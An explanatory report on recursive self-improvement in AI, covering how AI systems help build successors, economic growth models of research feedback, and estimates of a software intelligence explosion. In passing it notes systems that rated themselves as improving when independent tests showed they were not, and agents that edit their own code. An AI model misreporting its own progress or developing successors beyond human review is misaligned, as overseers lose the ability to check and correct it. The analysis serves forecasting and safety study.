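# Recursive self-improvement in AI: closed loop, partial automation or lossy progress

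## What self-improvement means when AI does AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an extreme form of this, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. For decades nobody could test the idea because no program could do a useful part of an AI researcher's job, but now some can. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that the leading AI companies already use their own best models, often before the public has access to them, to build the next ones.

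People disagree about where this leads. The process might eventually need no people and get faster with every round, or it might remain a useful but partial automation whose gains shrink as it goes on. Following the argument requires some knowledge of what AI research involves and how people measure its progress, and some care with the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which writers use for quite different things.

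### How a frontier model comes about

Almost all frontier models, those near the limit of what current AI can do, are large language models. A primer from Harvard's Belfer Center defines a large language model as one that learns from large collections of text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea).

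A project starts with a question, such as whether a method of handling long documents that uses less computing power would make the model's answers worse. Researchers form a hypothesis, design a test and decide how much scarce computing power to give the idea. An AI system can suggest hypotheses or propose a next step when an investigation has stalled, but people still make most of the choices. Favaro and Clark write that humans are, for now, better at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and deciding when to give up on an approach.

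AI systems contribute most to the next step, writing the code for the experiment. At first, Anthropic's staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 they had coding agents, which are models that use tools in a loop and observe the results until a task is finished. Current agents run the code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

To test a change, the team typically trains small models with and without it, watches for crashes and compares the outcomes. Agents can do much of this too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

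A change that survives small-scale tests can be used in pretraining, the large run in which the cluster adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model predicts text well. AI systems mainly help with the work surrounding this run. Toner and colleagues describe language models that filter training data at massive scale, a job that once required human judgment, and engineers can also have an agent rewrite training code to run faster.

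Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on many example tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Both methods need a lot of material, which AI systems can produce. One company employee who attended the Georgetown workshop was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises. He could not have built nearly as many himself.

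Throughout this work, teams test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and often have another language model grade the answers. An AI grader is cheap, but it can miss the same errors as the system it grades. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* cites an experiment in which systems rated themselves as improving, while independent tests showed that many were not.

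Finally, somebody decides which changes go into the next model and whether to release it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect. People also review code, and their review has become a bottleneck because agents write code so quickly. The company also has to raise money, hire staff and buy or rent chips. Toner and colleagues distinguish these functions from the core of AI research. A system that could design its successor unaided might still depend on people for the hardware to train it.

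### Measures of progress

Research of this kind makes models better, and it also reduces the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of that computation. Its example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, so algorithmic efficiency by this measure had grown about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, though, and gains at that scale may not match gains at the frontier.

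AI laboratories use computing power, or compute, in three ways. *Training compute* is used for the final run that produces a released model. *Experimental compute* is used for trial runs, such as training the small models with and without a change. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether they are answering a customer's question or writing code for the laboratory that made them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments. They found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on inference for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but the number is hard to interpret without a starting point.

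*Uplift* is the output of a person or laboratory with AI divided by their output without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed an uplift of about four from Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. One person's uplift on a task can be much larger than the uplift on a whole project. Suppose a ten-day project is half coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the project still takes 6.25 days, an uplift of 1.6.

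Capability itself is harder to measure. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its points have no natural unit, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a model trained with ten times the compute scores about 15 points higher, other things being equal. They warn that both the index and its main alternative, the time horizon, have flaws. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

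### Three meanings of one phrase

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement in a system's ability to improve, not just in its performance at some task. On this reading, a chess program would qualify if it became better at designing chess programs, including its own successors, but not if it only trained itself to play better chess.

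Usage has since drifted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a companion note, written by two of the same economists for METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. They find that people generally agree only that the phrase refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Any such feedback is enough for some people, among whom the note counts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk. By their standard, recursive self-improvement is already here. But that standard is low, because almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers.

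Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who expects friction to cancel much of the gain, reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, as when a quantity doubles every twelve months. If the doublings take twelve months, then nine, then six, growth is faster than exponential.

Favaro and Clark instead require full autonomy. In their essay, they define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they add that Anthropic has not reached that point. Their definition does not mention speed. Clark has not always used the term so strictly. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its own successor,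 from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

Academic usage is loose as well. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines 114 studies that built and tested an improvement loop, 90 of which call their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. The sample came from a search for that phrase and its close variants, so the count can't show how common the label is across AI research. But it does show how little a study can demonstrate and still use the label. To be included, a study needed a working loop that proposed and retained changes, an experiment and a claim of improvement, but not evidence that the improved system was better at making the next improvement.

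The word "self" can also mislead, because when Claude helps to train the next Claude, the old model does not change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the thing that improves as the whole research-and-development system, which consists of the models that help with research and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. This is closer to what companies do than the older picture of a single program rewriting its own code.

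### What improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour in use, and in 340 it improves its weights by training on data or rewards that it generated itself. Another 318 papers deal with improving the evaluator, which is whatever judges one version to be better than another, and 139 with improving the research process, as when an AI system forms hypotheses and runs experiments about AI. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

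The other axis is how far the loop is closed, which depends on who or what validates each improvement. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, automatic checks, such as test suites, validate changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. At the far end, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a language model draft an answer, criticise it and write a new version. With no outside check, the loop is closed in the survey's sense. But only that answer improves, the improvement is lost when the session ends, and the model is no better at answering the next question. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without external feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Most newer systems use an outside signal,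 such as the result of running the model's code.

An agent that edits its own tools goes further. The software around a model (its prompts, tools, memory and control code) is its *harness*, and a coding agent can rewrite it like any other software. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that edit their own codebases and grow a tree of modified versions. On the survey's axes, the improvement is in behaviour in use, and the check is in the middle position if people audit the benchmark results. The changes last and the edited agent makes the next edit, so the process is recursive. But developers have tended to build on the versions with the best benchmark scores, assuming that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Yudkowsky's definition depends on the difference between performance and capacity to improve. The underlying model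 also stays fixed. Gradient Flow cites an experiment in which harness changes alone raised a pass rate from 40 to 62 per cent, but adds that better prompts and workflows cannot supply abilities that the model lacks.

At the far end, a system would improve the research process itself by designing its successor, with no person reviewing the result. Some published work comes close. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude-based agents that designed every experiment in a project on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Nearly all the papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues sit in the middle position. They acknowledge that they can see industrial practice only through what the laboratories publish, so the survey may miss the most advanced work.

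Their use of "closed" covers even a single unreviewed answer. But in the debate over the future of AI research, a *closed loop* is an entire development process in which AI systems carry out every step of producing their successor, from choosing the question to deciding what to keep, with no human work needed. If AI systems do some of the steps and people do the rest, that is *partial automation*.

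### Two separate questions

Whether the loop is closed depends on who does the work, and there may never be a clear date when it closes. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and, in an important sense, is already under way. Even if AI systems could match human researchers at equal cost, companies might keep employing people because adoption is slow or regulation requires it.

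To judge whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time, though most writers use that phrase loosely for extremely rapid progress. They express the strength of each link in the loop as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Holding the outside inputs fixed matters because in practice they have been growing very fast. According to estimates in their paper, staff at frontier laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold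 a year. Fast progress could therefore owe a great deal to the extra people and chips.

Whether AI systems do all the research and whether progress speeds up are separate questions. A laboratory could hand every step to AI systems and still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Progress could also speed up year after year at a laboratory where the same 500 researchers chose every research question, if each new model raised their output by enough.

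## When a research feedback loop speeds up, holds steady or fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in which research builds on earlier results. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI laboratories and then extend it, first by letting AI systems do some of the research. The model alone is not enough to predict whether AI progress will accelerate, because nobody knows the values of all its parameters. But it has only a few, so people who disagree about recursive self-improvement can use it to identify which one they disagree about.

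### Jones's equation

In Jones's model, the pace of discovery depends on how much research labour there is and on how much researchers have already found. For AI, the stock of past findings is algorithmic efficiency, written A. Research labour is L, and Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the rate at which efficiency rises, say per year. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

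Both exponents are elasticities. One per cent more labour raises the yearly improvement by λ per cent, and λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, 1−β, is the *self-feedback* of research, which measures the net effect of past discoveries on the next one. They can make it easier by supplying tools and knowledge, or harder by using up the easy ideas.

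Percentage growth is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached, Ȧ/A, which equals L^λ / A^β. If β is positive, a team of constant size achieves a smaller percentage gain as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5, for example, the team's growth rate falls by 29 per cent by the time efficiency has doubled, and by half by the time it has quadrupled. Its yearly improvement still increases, but proportionally less than efficiency does. To hold the growth rate steady, the laboratory has to hire. If λ is also 0.5, it needs twice as many researchers every time efficiency doubles.

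Without AI, a team of fixed size would speed up only if self-feedback were above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that estimate it at well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Adding AI capability

The next version of the model adds two links. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, C, and capability, alongside human labour, produces improvements. Higher efficiency now affects research both directly, as in Jones's equation, and through what Cunningham and colleagues call the *core feedback loop*, in which better algorithms yield more capable models, which help to find better algorithms.

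Growth in efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the level of efficiency. With staff and computing power unchanged, growth therefore speeds up only if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent. With β at 0.5, such a rise adds 0.5 per cent to the yearly improvement through the direct route. Suppose the more efficient algorithms also make capability 2 per cent higher, and each per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the yearly improvement. The core loop then contributes 0.6 per cent, which brings the total to 1.1 per cent, and growth speeds up slightly. If each per cent of capability added only 0.2 per cent, the total would be 0.9 per cent and growth would slow.

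Elasticities multiply along a loop and add up across loops. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

self-feedback + (response of improvements to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The left-hand side is the total elasticity, E. The core loop only has to make up the amount by which self-feedback falls short of 1, so in this example any value above 0.5 is enough.

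A loop that falls short can still make a large difference when outside inputs are growing. Suppose λ and β are again 0.5, and the laboratory doubles its staff every year. Without AI, efficiency also settles into doubling every year. Adding a core loop worth 0.25 brings E to 0.75. Progress then speeds up until efficiency doubles every six months, and it holds that pace for as long as the hiring continues. The acceleration would be real and caused by AI, but the loop would still fail the test because growth would start to fade as soon as the hiring stopped.

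### What E does to the pace

With outside inputs fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(E−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last. The table shows doubling times for a laboratory whose first doubling takes six months, assuming E stays constant.

| E | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Unlimited doublings |
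|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months | 46 months |

When E is 0.8, the loop fades only in the sense that its growth rate falls. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years and keeps rising after that. When E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge because the slightest change in E would make the growth rate rise or fall.

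How far E is above 1 matters as much as whether it is above 1 at all. At an E of 1.02, the tenth doubling takes 5.3 months, and at 0.98 it takes 6.8. Even after nearly five years of data, noise in measures of AI progress could make the two hard to tell apart.

### Why efficiency would not become infinite

At an E of 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to 1. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after about 46 months. Cunningham's survey of definitions includes a term for this from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, a "Type II" growth explosion, in which output reaches infinity in finite time. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date.

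The result is infinite only because the formula is extended beyond the range where it could hold. If a model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, then under the formula, after 87 doublings, about twelve minutes before the 46 months are up, a laboratory could train an equally capable model with less than one operation. E has to fall long before that. Elasticities describe how research responds over some range of conditions, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change as particular inputs become scarce, so even a real acceleration might come in spurts.

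The formula also treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped with the next. But a laboratory has to run the experiment, train the new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time* and argues that modellers have neglected it. The paper finds that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that some growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at any date. Suppose every round takes three months, however clever the researchers are, and the first round doubles efficiency, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. Efficiency would rise more than 360,000-fold in two years and eventually outgrow any exponential, but it would still be finite on every date.

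Growth could be fast enough to worry about without ever becoming infinite. David Roodman, who fitted a similar curve to the history of world output in 2020, concluded that an explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". In the table, the first ten doublings take 35 months at an E of 1.2 and 121 months at 0.8, even though they raise efficiency to only about a thousand times its starting level.

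### Three factors to measure

Nobody can measure E directly from the data. To get closer to something measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that it alone drives improvements. This lets them use the record of mostly human research to predict what AI researchers would achieve. The prediction would be wrong if, for instance, AI researchers ran out of good ideas sooner than people do.

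Let λ now stand for the response of improvements to research effort as a whole. The condition becomes

(1−β) + λ × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides leaves β on the right. Dividing by β, which is legitimate as long as β is positive, gives

(λ/β) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

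The first factor, λ/β, is the *return to research*, r. It is the long-run percentage growth in a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency from one per cent growth in research effort. The ratio is easier to measure than λ or β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the gain from extra effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If a laboratory's research effort doubles every twelve months and its efficiency doubles every eight, r is 1.5.

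Measuring the growth of research effort requires combining people and chips into one figure, and Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of the research budget. They reason that a laboratory trying to keep its costs down will move money between salaries and computing until an extra dollar achieves as much in either, at which point each input's budget share equals its elasticity. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff and two thirds on experiments, and these grow at 30 and 90 per cent a year, its effort grows at 70 per cent. Another approach is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending, but no ready-made price index exists for AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Both approaches depend on steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues think past algorithmic progress was smooth enough to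 make that assumption reasonable, but it would stop being reasonable if self-improvement took hold.

The response of research effort to capability is the least certain of the three factors. One way to estimate it is to measure how much faster whole projects go with a better model. Another is to use budget shares again. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one per cent more of them adds about 0.2 per cent to research effort. A better model acts like a larger number of AI researchers, so the response to capability is 0.2 multiplied by how much a gain in quality is worth compared with a gain in numbers. The same improvement in models therefore strengthens the loop more at a laboratory that already relies heavily on them. No laboratory has published the budget share needed for this estimate.

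There is better evidence on how capability responds to efficiency. If halving the compute a model needs is as good as doubling the compute available, the many studies of how capability rises with training compute also apply to efficiency. But the two may not be exactly equivalent. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones, so some of the gain from better algorithms might appear only when training runs also grow.

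The units of capability, at least, don't matter, because a different scale would change the second and third factors in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged.

### The meaning of r under full automation

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the condition reduces to r > 1. Trammell (2026) describes the standard argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Better algorithms let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. One per cent more efficiency means one per cent more AI researchers and, since there is no other kind of research input, one per cent more research effort. The second and third factors in the condition therefore multiply to 1, which leaves only r.

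Much of the dispute is therefore about r. If efficiency has historically grown faster than the effort behind it, then on these assumptions a fully automated laboratory would keep accelerating. If efficiency has grown more slowly, the laboratory's progress would fade. The measures r and E pass 1 together but can otherwise differ. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives an r of 1.2 and an E of 1.1, while a λ of 0.4 gives an r of 0.8 and an E of 0.9.

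The r needed depends heavily on the simplifying assumptions. Counting AI researchers ignores the possibility that each one also gets better. If one per cent more efficiency produced 1.5 per cent more effort, an r of 0.67 would be enough. Multiplying two rough estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect puts the increase in effort between 1 and 2 per cent for research done wholly by AI systems, though one of the estimates is dated and combines studies of different tasks. But AI researchers may need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, which would raise the required r. If experiments accounted for half of research effort at the margin and their supply stayed fixed, r would have to exceed 2.

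The argument also uses a single number for two kinds of efficiency. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it, and only the second reduction lets a laboratory run more AI researchers. When Cunningham and colleagues separate the two, they get an additional loop, in which AI systems find ways to run models with less compute and the laboratory uses the freed compute to run more AI systems. This loop adds to the core loop, so it could make a laboratory's research accelerate when the core loop alone is too weak.

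Trammell himself objects that an r above 1 might not be enough. The standard model allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers, but it still implies that enough of them could raise the pace of research without limit, which he finds implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise productivity at a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its output per robot-hour in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar sequential steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but they don't shorten a training run whose later calculations depend on its earlier ones.

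A laboratory can therefore use only a limited amount of research effort productively at any moment. Trammell calls whatever raises this limit *parallelization technology*, and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, an r above 1 still leads to explosive growth. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, full automation could raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. In every case, an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs.

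It is unclear how soon the ceiling would matter. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share every log and line of code, so Trammell expects that replacing people with them could raise the ceiling a lot in one jump. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Until someone does this at sufficient scale, a historical estimate of r above 1 won't settle the question.

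### Closure and acceleration

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the model, acceleration depends on whether E exceeds 1, and E can be above or below 1 whether the loop is open or closed. The table gives one case for each combination.

| | Self-sustaining acceleration | No self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
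| Closed loop | AI systems do all the research, r is 1.2 and no ceiling limits how many can work at once. E is 1.1, and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. | AI systems do all the research, but r is 0.8. E is 0.9, and each doubling takes 7% more time than the last. |
| People still needed | 500 researchers choose every question, and each new model raises their output enough to bring E to 1.1. | Today's laboratories, on the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues: each extra ECI point has raised research productivity by about 9%, and acceleration would need 15%. |

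A research loop could close and still fade, because closing it may be a modest milestone. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, uses *adequacy* for the first point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. A laboratory at that point would have closed its loop but might well be slower than rivals that still employed people. Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion about the wider economy in their review of the economics of advanced AI. They find that automating all production would raise economic growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

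For the 500 researchers, the equation is

Ȧ = L^λ × C^a × A^(1−β)

where a is the response of improvements to capability. Without any people, L is zero and so is progress, which means that human work is strictly necessary. But as long as L stays at 500, L^λ is only a constant. It affects how fast research goes and has no effect on whether research speeds up. If a is large enough, E exceeds 1 and progress accelerates indefinitely with the same 500 people.

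The acceleration continues indefinitely only if *a* stays constant, which is doubtful. As models improve, the researchers would have more results to read and more decisions to make. If AI systems could not take over some of that judgment, better models would eventually add little, *a* would fall, and the acceleration would end with the loop still open. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining human tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model to many research sectors and to the income that AI brings in. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

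## The view that a closed loop would produce runaway progress

The argument for runaway progress goes back to three sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Later writers have kept its structure but start from a less capable machine. They have also tried to work out how fast the process would go, which Good's three sentences do not specify.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

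Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it should be able to design something better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer and could do the same. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

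Most of this argument is hard to reject if such a machine could exist and would not already be close to the best possible design. The weak step is the inference from a series of better machines to an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, yet none is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first. An explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too quickly, which is the growth condition from the Jones model.

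Yudkowsky's version gives a reason to expect the gains to continue. He uses recursive self-improvement to mean improvement in the ability to improve. People have invented better and better aids to thought, from writing to computers, but the brain that invents them has stayed much the same. If an AI system could redesign itself, each gain would also improve the designer, and the next gain might come sooner. This supports a strong core loop but doesn't establish how strong. In 2013 Yudkowsky used evidence from chess algorithms, human evolution and economic growth to argue that there would be an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds" (quoted in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*). That range spans a factor of more than 30 million, so the argument left the speed almost completely open.

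### Researchers who can be copied

Good's machine had to be far more intelligent than any living person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a chain of events that starts with human-level AI. The modern argument also starts there, because AIs that were only as good at research as humans would still have large advantages in number and speed.

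Eth and Davidson set out this argument in detail in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Because sceptics often object that better AI needs better chips, and that chip factories take years to build, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing on the day such systems arrived. Any further progress would have to come from software, by which they mean everything except hardware: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. If software progress still kept accelerating, they would call the result a *software intelligence explosion*.

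Eth and Davidson first estimated how many AI researchers a laboratory could run. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a laboratory that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. For the models of early 2025, they estimated that there would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years as training runs grew. Under the scaling rule they use, a laboratory with a hundred times as much training compute should make its model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute, so a hundred times the compute can run ten times as many copies.

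These researchers could also share everything they learned, work around the clock, copy themselves after agreeing on a plan, and return to a saved backup when a line of work failed.

The first systems to match human experts might need a great deal of compute to run, though. If an AI researcher had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think this stage would be short, because they estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability has been halving about every six months. They also expect research to speed up before the loop closes. Once AI systems do 95 per cent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 5 per cent, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before.

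Adding so many researchers would make progress faster at once. Eth and Davidson suggest, as a rough estimate, that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months. They use a toy model to explain whether progress would keep accelerating. In the model, progress consists of papers, and the laboratory starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last two months, then three, then four and a half, because the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce. If the number of papers needed rises only from two to three to four and a half, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

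The dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress is a return to research, r, of 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. From past progress in algorithms, Eth and Davidson estimate that r would be between 0.5 and 2 with computing power fixed. They give a software intelligence explosion a probability of 30 to 60 per cent if the supply of chips stops growing and nobody intervenes to slow it down. They hesitated to publish a number because they feared readers would take it too seriously. In practice the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which they think makes some kind of intelligence explosion more likely.

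Even if self-improvement slows over time, it could be fast for a while. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is only 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves roughly 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is comparable to AI's yearly gain when they wrote, which also depended on better chips and more spending. So if a government froze the supply of chips at the point of full automation, AI might still improve at its usual pace for another year.

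Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train a new model. If every generation needs a training run of several months, even a brilliant workforce would spend most of its time waiting. A laboratory could, however, use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they fit into 20 months. Gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the models, so progress speeds up less. They conclude that training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it, though they admit that a laboratory might be unable to shorten its runs while keeping r above 1.

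### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden assume full automation and ask how dramatic the result would be. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each system as able as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that computing power stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. They simulate progress many times with a version of the Jones equation, each time drawing the values of four parameters at random from the ranges below.

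| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of software progress at full automation | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to the number of researchers (elasticity) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The jump is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour because extra labour has diminishing returns. In Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, since people or machines working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold, for about 15-fold altogether. Other methods give similar estimates. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole 2-fold to 20-fold.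 Davidson and Houlden converted these answers to about 10-fold for software alone, but chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements by then.

Their r differs slightly from the ratio defined earlier. It already includes the effects of the fixed supply of experimental compute and of AI researchers getting better as well as more numerous, so the threshold for acceleration stays at 1. Their r also falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible.

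The least certain estimate is how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, while the human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in 30 years of learning. If so, software could become 10,000 times more efficient by learning as efficiently as people do. They argue that human learning is also far from the limit, because people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant material and have brains that evolution could only adjust blindly. Allowing wide margins, they estimate a possible improvement of between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. They concede that this is partly guesswork and that such a gain would be unprecedented. The largest gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

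The simulations put the chance of at least three years of AI progress occurring within one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 per cent. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and computing power combined. Three years of progress separate GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separate GPT-3.5 from o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Allowing for training time hardly changes the results. In a version where AI's contribution builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30 per cent, probably because that version also uses more optimistic values for r and the room for improvement.

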